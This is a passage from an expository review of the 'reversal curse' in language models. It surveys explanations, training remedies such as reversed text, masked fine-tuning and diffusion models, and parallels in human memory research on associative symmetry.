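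Kevin Meng and colleagues used this picture to edit facts in trained models by writing a new value for the key that represents a subject. If memory is directed in this way, such an edit should change answers only in the direction of the edit. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues (2024) found this pattern, with edits failing to update knowledge in the reverse direction. A directed memory could still hold a fact in both directions if it had an entry for each, but the gradient of "A then B" writes only one of them.

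### The order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the failure by the order in which a model predicts tokens. Any joint probability of two tokens can be split in two ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) p(x₁ | x₂)

The two products are equal for a true probability distribution, but a left-to-right model learns the factors of the first, and its training doesn't make its predictions agree with the second. Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the factorization curse. The tokens in a text of length D can be predicted in D! (D factorial) different orders, and ordinary training uses only one of them.

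The four-token model still contains some information about the reverse direction. If all four tokens are equally common in first position, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A came before a given B as 0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.39, against 0.20 for each of the others. This can be calculated by querying the model for P(B | k) for every token k, but the model doesn't do this calculation when it generates the next token after B. A multiple-choice question makes a similar calculation possible by supplying the candidates, which is consistent with what Lin and colleagues found.

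On this account, the failure should appear even with arbitrary pairs of token strings, because it has nothing to do with logic. Training on text reversed token by token should not fix it, because the model would produce the second token of a two-token name before the first. Kitouni and colleagues tested both predictions with made-up keys and values, each several tokens long.

| Training method | Value from key | Key from value |
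|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100% | 0% |
| Left to right, with reversed copies of the text | 100% | 0% |
| Filling in a fixed share of hidden tokens | 21% | 22% |
| Filling in a randomly varying share of hidden tokens | 100% | 100% |

The last method trains a model to predict any part of a text from any other part. On biographies of 10,000 invented people, a model trained this way recovered 68% of names from birth dates, while a left-to-right model recovered none. The advantage was smaller on harder material. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the method reached 7.9% in the reverse direction, against 4.3% for a left-to-right model of the same size, and did slightly worse in the trained direction (11% against 14%).

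Unlike the other explanations, this account also predicts trouble on tasks that don't involve reversing facts. Kitouni and colleagues gave models a small map of paths leading out from one point and asked for the path to a given endpoint. Left-to-right models scored 50%, the score expected from choosing between the paths at random, while the model trained to predict in any order scored 100%.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) seems to contradict this. It argues that the next-token loss has no preferred direction, because reversing every text in a corpus leaves the training problem the same apart from relabelling. This is true in one sense. Suppose a corpus contains "A B" and "C B" equally often. Reading forwards, a perfect model gives A and C a probability of one half each, for a loss of log 2, and then predicts B with certainty, for no further loss. Reading backwards, it predicts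 B with certainty and then gives A and C one half each. The total loss is log 2 per text in both directions.

He claims more than this in his theorem, where he equates a model's loss on the original text with a relabelled copy's loss on the reversed text. He gets this equality in the proof sketch by also reversing the causal mask, the rule that lets a model see only earlier tokens. The model then predicts each token from the same tokens as before, so the equality is little more than a change of notation. An ordinary model trained on reversed text keeps its original mask and has to learn different conditional probabilities.

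A model can store each fact in one direction even if the corpus as a whole is symmetric. If we train the four-token model on "B then A" instead, P(A | B) rises to 0.475 and P(B | A) stays at 0.25. Training does not inherently favor either order, but it strengthens only the order that appears in the data. Sahasrabudhe traces part of the reversal curse to the symmetry and suggests adding explicit signals of direction to training. He reports no experiments, and the results of Kitouni and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their models improved when training depended less on direction.

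### When a left-to-right model does reverse

Wang and Sun showed that left-to-right prediction doesn't always lead to the reversal curse. They trained standard GPT-2-style models on facts built from six relations and their inverses. Each entity and relation had a single trainable vector instead of a name made of several tokens. The training data stated facts about some entities in both orders and facts about others in one order only. On the missing reversals, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, where a right answer ranked first counts as 1, one ranked second counts as ½, and so on. Wang and Sun trained for three million steps and reported the best test score from any point in training, which inflates the result somewhat, but random guessing would score close to zero.

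A change to the hand calculation shows how this can happen. Let each entity have one trainable vector that serves both as input and as output, and let a matrix W stand for the relation and V for its inverse. Training on "A, relation, B" now moves e_B as well as W, by η(1 − p_B) W e_A, where p_B is the model's probability for B before the step. That movement alone changes the reverse score, e_A · V e_B, by

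η (1 − p_B) e_A · V W e_A

If the model has learned from other pairs that V undoes W, then V W e_A equals e_A and the change is positive. With η = 1, p_B = 0.25 and vectors of length 1, the change is 0.75, compared with zero in the original calculation. When B is an answer, training adjusts the same vector that the model uses when B is in the question, so learning one direction helps with the other.

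Wang and Sun's result is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, whose models failed even though their entities were also single tokens. Wang and Sun used far more data. They stated at least 2,500 entities in both orders, compared with 140 pairs for Zhu, Huang and colleagues, and used six pairs of relations instead of one. Neither paper tests whether this difference in data explains the different results.

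When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and had ten entities share each token, standard models scored 0.0% on reversals regardless of depth. Wang and Sun connect this failure to the binding problem, a long-standing question in cognitive science about how a brain or a network joins scattered information into one concept. They suggest that a transformer forms one representation of an entity in its lower layers when it reads the name and a different one in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, so what it learns about one does not transfer to the other.

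They also suspect that similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let a and b be the representations of two names, and let α and β list how strongly each name activates the hidden units of a layer. If both names occur in one training step with loss L, the representation of the first changes by

Δa = −η |α|² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the loss, and the second adds the correction for b. If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then |α|² = 2 and α · β = 1, so a third of the total weight goes to the correction for b.

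Unlike the factorization account, this account predicts that overlapping names and greater depth should make reversal harder. To test this, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, so that an entity has the same representation in both roles. With two layers, the model reversed facts with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.86. The score fell to 0.23 with 21 layers, and deeper models scored almost zero when twenty entities shared each token. Adding a memory layer that keeps names apart raised the scores a great deal, but it didn't help a model that still predicted tokens. This suggests that the mismatch between an entity's representations in the two roles is the more basic obstacle.

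In the successful design, the builders have to mark where each name ends, and the memory layer treats every name as a different entity, which would hinder learning about a person with two names. Wang and Sun acknowledge both limits. They call their account a conjecture, and their evidence comes from artificial facts, so it doesn't establish that the same two problems cause the reversal curse in a large commercial model.

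### The Identity Bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary model and loss and changed only the training data, adding sentences that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, and none puts Bob before Alice.

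Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer that differs from the one in the earlier theorem. The relation now contributes to the answer, and the model stores its weights as a product of two matrices instead of one free matrix. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours matrices with simple, shared structure. A single pair, with the relation left out, gives the idea. The forward fact requires a high score for B after A, and the identity sentences require high scores for A after A and for B after B. Only the reverse score, x, is free:

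| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | x |
| Score of B | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this matrix is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The lowest-norm matrix that fits the training data therefore also contains the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences, only the bottom left entry has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when all the other entries are 0.

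The model cannot answer "Who is Bob's wife?" from the high score for A after B alone, because B after B scores just as high. The word "wife" has to determine which name the model outputs. Ma and colleagues assume that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband". Training on husbands makes "husband" raise the scores of the men's names relative to the women's, so "wife" automatically does the opposite. Word vectors in real models do show patterns of this kind, but the assumption builds the inverse relation into the small model, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

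The simple version of the method failed in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 randomly matched couples, adding sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", but the model never learned to reverse the facts. It often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. It succeeded when the training data included a longer form, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Bob is Bob" and six copies of each forward fact. With this data, the model has to predict the name Bob from both "Alice's husband" and "Bob", which encourages it to represent them alike. Once it does, what it has learned about the wife of Alice's husband also applies to the wife of Bob.

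Accuracy on the reversed questions rose to nearly 50%, against about zero for training on the forward facts alone, and a test with parents and children gave a similar figure. The method is sensitive to details, with accuracy ranging from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. The theory doesn't predict this effect of name length, or the failure of the simple version, which is mathematically equivalent to the longer version in the one-layer model. The effect of name length fits better with the idea that models have difficulty assembling names from tokens.

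These results count against the strongest claims that the failure is unavoidable. The Llama model answered about half of the reversed questions without training on the reversed facts. Allen-Zhu and Li had concluded that generative models cannot search their knowledge in reverse, and much later work assumed that a left-to-right model can answer a reversed question only if its training text states the fact in that order. The theorems of Zhu, Huang and colleagues still hold for models that satisfy their assumptions, but they do not apply to a one-layer transformer with different assumptions.

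The reversal curse remains the expected outcome of ordinary training, because ordinary text seldom contains sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Adding such sentences requires knowing in advance which relations are inverses of each other. The sentences must also be true, and "The child of Alice's parent is Alice" picks out the right person only if Alice has no siblings.

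## Training changes that restore the reverse direction

Unlike most remedies for the reversal curse, the Identity Bridge never trains the model to produce A from B. Some of the others rewrite the training text so that B comes before A, and some change the task so that the model has to fill in a missing A while it can see B. These methods can raise accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to above 90%, but a high score doesn't show whether the model has learned to reverse facts or has stored each fact twice.

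### Reversed copies of the text

The most direct remedy is to add a reversed copy of every training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained ordinary left-to-right models on both copies and compared several ways of making the reversed one. Their methods would turn "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into copies like these:

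| Unit of reversal | Reversed copy |
|---|---|
| Single words | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Words, with names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Random segments | to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / Syracuse / born in / Cruise was |

Golovneva and colleagues describe the reversed text as a second language that the model learns alongside the first. The model can easily tell which one it is reading, so training on the reversed copies does little harm to its normal writing. For the method to work, though, facts learned in the reversed language have to carry over to questions in ordinary English.

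Adding reversed copies of the training text restores the reverse direction reliably only if the words within each name stay in order. In a test with pairs of made-up names, models trained without reversed copies scored 0% on the reversals. Adding copies reversed word by word raised this to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the copies also reverse the names, a problem Kitouni and colleagues identified. When the copies kept names whole, accuracy was 100% at every name length.

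A model trained on biographies of invented people and copies reversed word by word could supply 99.3% of surnames from a full set of biographical details, but no full names. When the reversed copies kept names whole, it supplied 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of surnames on their own, apparently because it could produce a surname only after writing the first name. No version could identify a person from a birth date alone.

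Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on facts about invented people, similar to those Berglund and colleagues used. The table gives the model's accuracy on reversed questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed copies, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
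| With reversed copies, random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

The second method fails on description-first facts because it keeps names intact but scrambles the descriptions that the model has to produce. Random segments are often long enough to keep a description together. Accuracy in the trained order changed by a few points at most.

The benefit was smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used reversed text in a model's original training. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on one trillion tokens in both directions, and compared them with a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal order, which took the same amount of computation. Given ten attempts to name a celebrity from a parent's name, the best reverse-trained model succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 3.9% for the ordinary one, but it averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, against 49.4%. The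 model trained with random segments averaged 48.8% on the benchmarks but named the celebrity only 6.6% of the time. An ordinary model trained on only the one trillion tokens averaged 47.5%, so a developer who is short of text rather than computing power would lose nothing on these benchmarks by adding the reversed copies.

Other researchers have tried to change word order with less damage to the language. Qingyan Guo and colleagues (2024) had a language model cut each sentence into meaningful chunks, then shuffled or reversed the chunks. Golovneva and colleagues point out that the cutting takes extra computation and that Guo's team applied it only to fine-tuning on short sentences. Lu et al. (2024), in *Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs*, added sentences with the entities in reverse order, along with question-and-answer pairs that kept the meaning.

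Paraphrases can also change the order of the facts while staying grammatical. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini write ten paraphrases of each of 94 Wikipedia articles about 2025 events. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39.6% on backward questions after training on paraphrases that kept the original order, and 62.8% after training on paraphrases that changed it. Paraphrases therefore help with reversal mainly when some of them state the facts in the order the question requires.

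### Filling in hidden words

Changing the training task avoids the need to rewrite each fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) argued early on that the next-token task partly caused the reversal curse. The main alternative is masked language modelling, which was used to train Google's BERT (2018) and in the hidden-token training that Kitouni and colleagues tested. If Uriah Hawthorne's name is hidden in a sentence about him, the model has to produce the name while it can see the title *Abyssal Melodies*.

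Unlike BERT, chat models write text from left to right, but Pan and colleagues found a way to give an ordinary chat model a similar task. Their masked fine-tuning puts a copy of a document in the prompt, with 5% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random, and trains the model to write out the original. If the copy reads "____ composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the title comes before the model must write "Uriah Hawthorne", so the model learns to produce the name after reading the title while still predicting from left to right.

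Pan and colleagues compared methods on the invented people from Berglund and colleagues, 100 invented biographies and the Wikipedia articles. They scored each answer by the share of expected words it contained. The table gives scores on reversed questions for the Llama model and, in the last row, for LLaDA, a model of similar size that was trained from the start to fill in hidden words.

| Training | Name first | Description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
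|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary, with same-order paraphrases | 0.4% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| Reversed copies, names kept whole | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA, hidden-word training | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

The Llama model scored 12.7% on the backward Wikipedia questions before any fine-tuning, so those scores start from a higher baseline. All the scores come from the best point in each training run, which inflates them slightly.

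In a control run, Pan and colleagues replaced the partly masked document with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The improvement therefore came from the visible parts of the document, and varying the prompt alone did not help. Leaving the whole document visible also failed, because the model could then copy it without learning it.

Pan and colleagues' result for reversed copies conflicts with the 89.7% that Golovneva and colleagues reported for the same method. Pan and colleagues used a different model and trained it without paraphrases, and they didn't test the stronger version of the method, which uses random segments. Their comparison may therefore understate how well reversed copies work.

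Masked fine-tuning makes each training example about twice as long. In the Wikipedia experiment, this doubled the computation per step and raised peak memory use by about a third. But the model needed fewer steps, so Pan and colleagues estimate that the total computation needed to reach its best accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning also doesn't require writing paraphrases.

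### Diffusion language models

Developers can also train a model to fill in hidden words from the beginning and use it to generate text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built LLaDA this way, with 8 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens of training text. For each text, the procedure picks a number t between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability t. The model then minimises the average of

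(1/t) × Σ −log p(hidden token | visible text)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t stops heavily hidden texts from dominating just because they have more gaps. To write an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and predicts them all at once. It then keeps some predictions, usually the most confident, hides the rest again and repeats. This process is called masked diffusion.

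Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on lines of Chinese poetry. It supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the preceding line 42.4%, while GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's accuracy was similar in both directions, but it was only modestly better than GPT-4o on preceding lines and far worse on next lines. As in the celebrity experiment, the training data are unknown, so fine-tuning on new facts is a better test.

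Jeon and colleagues ran that kind of test, fine-tuning models in one direction on facts about parents and children and on T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities. They required exact answers. LLaDA answered between 44% and 82% of the reversed questions, and Dream, a diffusion model that started out as an autoregressive one, answered between 35% and 54%. Three autoregressive models answered between 0% and 16%. One of them, Qwen-3.5, a newer model built for reasoning, scored at most 3%, although the limit of 32 tokens per answer was too short for it to reason first.

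Diffusion doesn't remove the curse entirely. On the family facts, LLaDA scored 77% and 88% in the trained directions but 48% and 44% in reverse. *DiffER* (2026) attributes the remaining failures to three causes: broken-up representations of names, training data that favour one direction, and too few examples of how relations fit together. Its remedy improves results in both directions, but part of it creates reversed data from facts already organised as entity, relation and entity, and most text isn't organised that way.

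Nie and colleagues say LLaDA's original training took 130,000 GPU hours, about as many as an autoregressive model of the same size would need for the same amount of text. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues reply that this measure isn't directly comparable between the two kinds of model, and that LLaDA performs comparably on practical tasks. LLaDA has a clearer disadvantage when writing answers, because it can't use the standard technique of saving earlier calculations as the text grows.

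### Why filling one gap helps with another

Jeon and colleagues argue that hiding words during training can't fully explain why a model can answer the reversed question. When a model trains on "A is B" with A hidden, it learns to fill in the gap before B, as in "____ is B". The reversed question, "B is ____", puts the gap after B. That arrangement never appears in training, so something else must transfer what the model learned from one position to the other.

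In their one-layer model, every visible token adds to the scores of the candidates for the gap. The contribution of B to the score of A is

α × Y(A, B)

Here Y(A, B) is a stored number for how strongly B supports A, regardless of where B appears in the sentence. The attention weight α, the share of attention that the blank gives to B, does depend on position. Training on "____ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model uses the same number to answer the reversed question.

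The four-token example from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose every stored number starts at 0, the step size is 1, and α is 0.5 in both arrangements. P(A) starts at 0.25. One training step on "____ is B" raises Y(A, B) by 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and lowers the other three numbers stored for B by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Counting only the contribution from B, the reversed question now gives

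P(A) = exp(0.1875) / (exp(0.1875) + 3 exp(−0.0625)) ≈ 0.30

Left-to-right training on "A then B" left P(A) at exactly 0.25. If the gap position put only a tenth of its attention on B when B came first, P(A) would rise only to about 0.26. The model therefore needs both the stored number and enough attention from the gap to B when B comes first.

Most current language models encode position with RoPE, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on the distance between the tokens. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements have a positive expected correlation, which is at least 0.337 for equal distances of up to 50 tokens. The proof assumes a particular pattern of variation in the vectors, which they call an idealisation and don't claim to have found in practical models.

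Their experiments support this more directly. They trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which a target always came before its partner, then tested whether the models could predict the target when the order was reversed. A model that added position information to the tokens themselves scored 11.5%, one using RoPE scored 43.1%, and one using ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores according to distance, scored 99.8%. All three trained on the same hidden-word task, so that task alone can't explain the differences. An autoregressive model of similar design scored 0%.

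ALiBi's near-perfect score came on sequences that contained no relation, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring order. With a relation such as "taller than", ignoring order would produce false answers. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are inverses, or when it will reverse facts that it shouldn't.

The theory also implies that the model stores a fact as two separate numbers. Y(A, B) is the support that B gives to A, and Y(B, A) is the support that A gives to B. Masked training can strengthen both from a single sentence, but the model doesn't calculate either from the other.

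### One fact, two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside trained models to see whether the two directions of a fact share an entry. They trained small models from scratch on simple invented facts, which were three-token strings linking 1,000 entities through 20 relations and their inverses. They fine-tuned larger models on nonsense facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and on celebrity facts about the invented people of Berglund and colleagues. These models were a 340-million-parameter version of BERT, trained by masked language modelling, and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained by masked fine-tuning.

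The training data stated many facts in both orders, so that a model could learn that the relations reverse, but stated the test facts in only one. Ordinary next-token training scored near 0% on the missing reversals. The other methods gave these results:

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source entity never a prediction target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
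| Nonsense | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The gap between the two methods on nonsense and celebrity facts is hard to interpret because BERT and Gemma differ in size and design. The last column is more important. In those runs, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the relation and B as before but never hid A, which they call the source entity. A still appeared next to B throughout training, yet reversal accuracy fell to zero, so seeing the fact and learning to predict its other parts weren't enough.

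In further runs on the simple facts, every variant of masked fine-tuning that sometimes hid A had some success, but masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when both A and B were prediction targets.

The forward direction can fail in the same way. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model without ever hiding B, it scored 0% on "A > ____", where the answer is B, although every training example had shown it B in that position. They suggest this may matter for chatbots, because developers often train them to predict only the answers in example conversations. Information that appears only in the questions could influence the answers without the model being able to recall it.

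The models that reversed successfully had learned to produce A only where the relation made it the right answer, not whenever B appeared. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this by training the models on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then asking them to complete the false statement "glon are more dangerous than ____". None answered "femp", and the rate was also 0% in the same test on simple facts.

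To see how the models stored the facts, the researchers recorded activity in the feed-forward layers at the point where a model gives its answer. They measured the angle between the activity for a fact and the activity for its reversal, averaging over 20 facts. If both directions shared a representation, their activity should have been more alike than that of unrelated facts. In both kinds of model, the activity for the reversal remained far from that for the original. Some distance is expected even with shared storage, because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other. The comparison with unrelated facts partly accounts for this, since their answers differ too.

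In some language models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". A model might also have one standard step from any fact to its reversal, even if the two entries are far apart. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the model's activity for each reversal from its activity for the original fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell which differences came from reversals. A score near 50% would be no better than chance.

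The probe couldn't distinguish a reversal from an unrelated fact after masked fine-tuning, whereas after masked language modelling it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source entity. The researchers conclude that both methods store the reverse as a second entry and that neither shows a reusable operation for reversing facts. Their account of how the entries are organised is less secure, because the distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by source entity more strongly, while the researchers interpret the probe results as showing the opposite.

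As Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe can't rule out a systematic nonlinear mapping from facts to their reversals. This is a serious limitation, because transformer layers perform many nonlinear operations. But the experiment in which A was never a prediction target doesn't depend on the probe. If those models had such a mapping, it didn't help them reverse facts in which they had never had to predict A.

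### Reversing facts in context

Models reverse facts easily when the facts are in their context, and two papers from 2025 try to use this ability. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen, Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues either fine-tuned a model on a set of documents containing invented information or placed the same documents in its prompt. They then asked the model questions that went beyond what the documents stated. Some questions reversed a fact, and others required a simple deduction from several facts.

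The test materials included the nonsense comparisons, the invented celebrities and a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, in which "gruds" might stand for dogs and "abmes" for mammals. Overall, the model generalised more flexibly from documents in its prompt than from fine-tuning on the same documents. The celebrity results matched the pattern Berglund and colleagues had found. However, fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge.

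Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues then used in-context learning, which had generalised better, to improve fine-tuning. They put training documents in the model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added this text to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model generalised better, including on reversals. People don't have to write the reversed facts, because the model can infer them when the originals are in its context.

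The improvement requires extra computation, and somebody has to decide in advance which inferences to write down. Writing one reversal per fact is manageable, but conclusions that combine facts are harder to cover because 1,000 facts already form 499,500 pairs. Any mistakes the model makes in its inferences also become training data.

The second paper, *Latent Learning*, by Lampinen, Martin Engelcke and colleagues, suggests waiting to make the inference until someone asks the question. Psychologists use "latent learning" to mean learning something that doesn't help with the current task but may help with a later one. A model that trains on "A is B" only needs to predict B, so the information it would need to name A when asked about B is latent. The paper argues that learning in the weights tends to lose such information, and that a system could recover it from episodic memory, a store of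 particular past experiences.

To test this, the researchers gave models an "oracle" that placed the relevant earlier training examples in context with each new problem. The models then did better on reversals and several other tasks, including navigating to places in a simulated environment. Retrieval alone wasn't always enough. It worked best when training had also included single examples in which the model had to use one part of the text to predict another, which taught it to use retrieved material.

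Unlike an oracle, a practical system wouldn't always find the right example. The search should still be easy for simple reversals, because a text search for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" finds the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" just as readily as a search for "Tom Cruise" does. Finding the right document is harder when a question requires a chain of facts and shares no words with some of them.

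### Reversed answers without a general rule

A model with a general rule for reversal could use the inverse of a relation to produce A from B for any fact it had stored, without separate training in that direction for each new fact. The high scores from training on reversed copies and from masked training are weak evidence of such a rule, because both methods train the model to produce A from B for the same facts that are in the test.

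Coda-Forno and colleagues gave their models a good opportunity to learn to reverse simple facts, since the training set contained 39,800 of the 40,000 possible sequences and lacked only 200 reversals. Models trained in the ordinary way still failed on those 200. Wang and Sun's left-to-right models did reverse many untrained facts after very long training on similar data, so models don't inevitably store the two directions separately. It isn't clear which difference between the two experiments explains the opposite results.

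Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that one could say the masked models generalise and regard separate storage as a detail of how they do it. The distinction may not matter to a user who only wants correct answers, but a model that stores the two directions separately has to learn both, and a later correction to one may leave the other unchanged. They therefore propose training methods that tie the two directions together, for example by penalising a model when its forward and reverse answers are inconsistent.

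Reversal in context is closer to a general rule because a model can do it with names it has never seen, but it works only on text in the context window.

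## Whether people and animals reverse what they learn

People also have trouble reversing some of what they learn, most consistently sequences. Most of us are slower to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found backward recall harder. Recalling one member of a learned pair when given the other is a different task, and with pairs of familiar words the difference between the two directions is usually small or absent. Inferring that a word stands for an object, after learning only that the object goes with the word, is a third task.

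### Sequences

When people recall a list of words in any order they like, they tend to follow the order of the list. *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (Kahana, 2002) reports that after recalling one word, people are about twice as likely to recall the word that followed it next as the word that preceded it. The bias appears in long and short lists and in younger and older people, and it persists when a demanding distraction comes between one word and the next. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found that people did better when an earlier word in a list was the cue for a later one than the reverse, even when the list had only three words.

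Backward recall may also depend on a different process from forward recall. Berglund and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Shu-Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky in which changes to the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Someone who wants the letter before M can recite the alphabet forwards from J until they reach M, much as GPT-4 found an earlier Bible verse through its number.

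These findings show that human memory for sequences has a direction. The comparison with autoregressive models has some merit, since they learn a sentence as a sequence of tokens. But answering a question about who directed a film requires recalling one of two things that a sentence connected, not reciting the sentence backwards.

### Pairs

Psychologists have studied learned connections with pairs of unrelated words. A participant studies "journey – worship", for example, and is later given one word and tries to recall the other. For the first half of the twentieth century, most researchers assumed that the link from the first word to the second was stronger than the reverse. In 1962 Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed the principle of associative symmetry, according to which a pair forms a single unit that either word can bring back.

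Asch and Ebenholtz attributed the forward advantage in earlier experiments to the training method. Participants had seen the first item of each pair and practised producing the second, which made the second item easier to recall whatever the cue. Their own evidence was weak. Kahana points out that they showed the first item for three seconds and then both items for three more, which gave people time to rehearse the pair in both orders. Their critical comparison had only 12 participants, who each learned 8 pairs of nonsense syllables.

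Practice producing an item matters for language models too. In work by Coda-Forno and colleagues, models never reversed a fact if they had never had to predict its source entity. But a lack of practice can't fully explain the reversal curse. In the prompt-tuning test by Berglund and colleagues, the right description made a name no easier to predict than a wrong description did, even though the model had had the same amount of practice producing the name in both cases.

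Better evidence for symmetry in people came from Bennet Murdock's experiments in the 1960s, which Kahana reviews. Murdock showed people short lists of word pairs and found that they recalled the pairs almost equally well in both directions, regardless of a pair's position in the list or whether it appeared once or three times. Kahana then had fifteen students study lists of 12 noun pairs, reading each pair aloud from left to right during the two seconds it was on the screen. After a distracting task, they saw one word and tried to say its partner.

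| Times the pair appeared | Recall of second word from first | Recall of first word from second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 71.8% |

The overall averages were 56.9% forwards and 56.5% backwards. Equal averages don't prove that each pair forms a single unit, however, because a person could store two separate links that happen to be equally strong on average. In that case, success with a pair in one direction would say little about success with the same pair in the other. Kahana therefore tested every pair twice, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and measured the agreement between the tests with a statistic called Yule's Q:

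Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of pairs a person recalled on both tests, d is the number recalled on neither, and b and c are the numbers recalled on only one. If someone recalled 45 pairs on both tests, 45 on neither and 5 on each test alone, Q would be about 0.98. If all four numbers were 25, Q would be 0.

The average Q was 0.91 for tests in opposite directions and 0.88 for tests in the same direction. Recalling "worship" from "journey" therefore predicted recalling "journey" from "worship" about as well as it predicted answering the same question correctly again. Kahana warns that other factors can raise such correlations, such as people paying more attention to some pairs, so he relies on the comparison between the two conditions rather than on how high either figure is.

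### One link or two

Kahana relates his result to mathematical models of memory that closely resemble the one-step calculation for language models. Each word is a vector, and learning the pair A–B adds a term to a matrix W. If the memory stores only the forward link, the term is b aᵀ, which has the same form as the weight update from training on "A then B" and the same one-way effect. A memory that works both ways needs another term:

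W = γ_f b aᵀ + γ_b a bᵀ

The numbers γ_f and γ_b are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Kahana shows that when the vectors are long enough and the strengths vary from pair to pair, the correlation between forward and backward retrieval approaches the correlation between γ_f and γ_b. His experiment therefore suggests that in people, pairs with stronger forward links also tend to have stronger backward links. In the one-step calculation for a language model, γ_b stays at zero however large γ_f becomes.

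Another kind of model in Kahana's analysis stores the pair as a whole, by associating the sum of the two vectors with itself:

(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ = a aᵀ + b aᵀ + a bᵀ + b bᵀ

If a and b are orthogonal and have length 1, either of them now retrieves a + b. The terms a aᵀ and b bᵀ link each word to itself, as the sentences added in the Identity Bridge do ("The name of Alice is Alice"). The expansion gives the same matrix that the theory behind the Identity Bridge predicts, with every entry equal to 1. Kahana's data are consistent with both this kind of model and one with two separate but closely correlated links.

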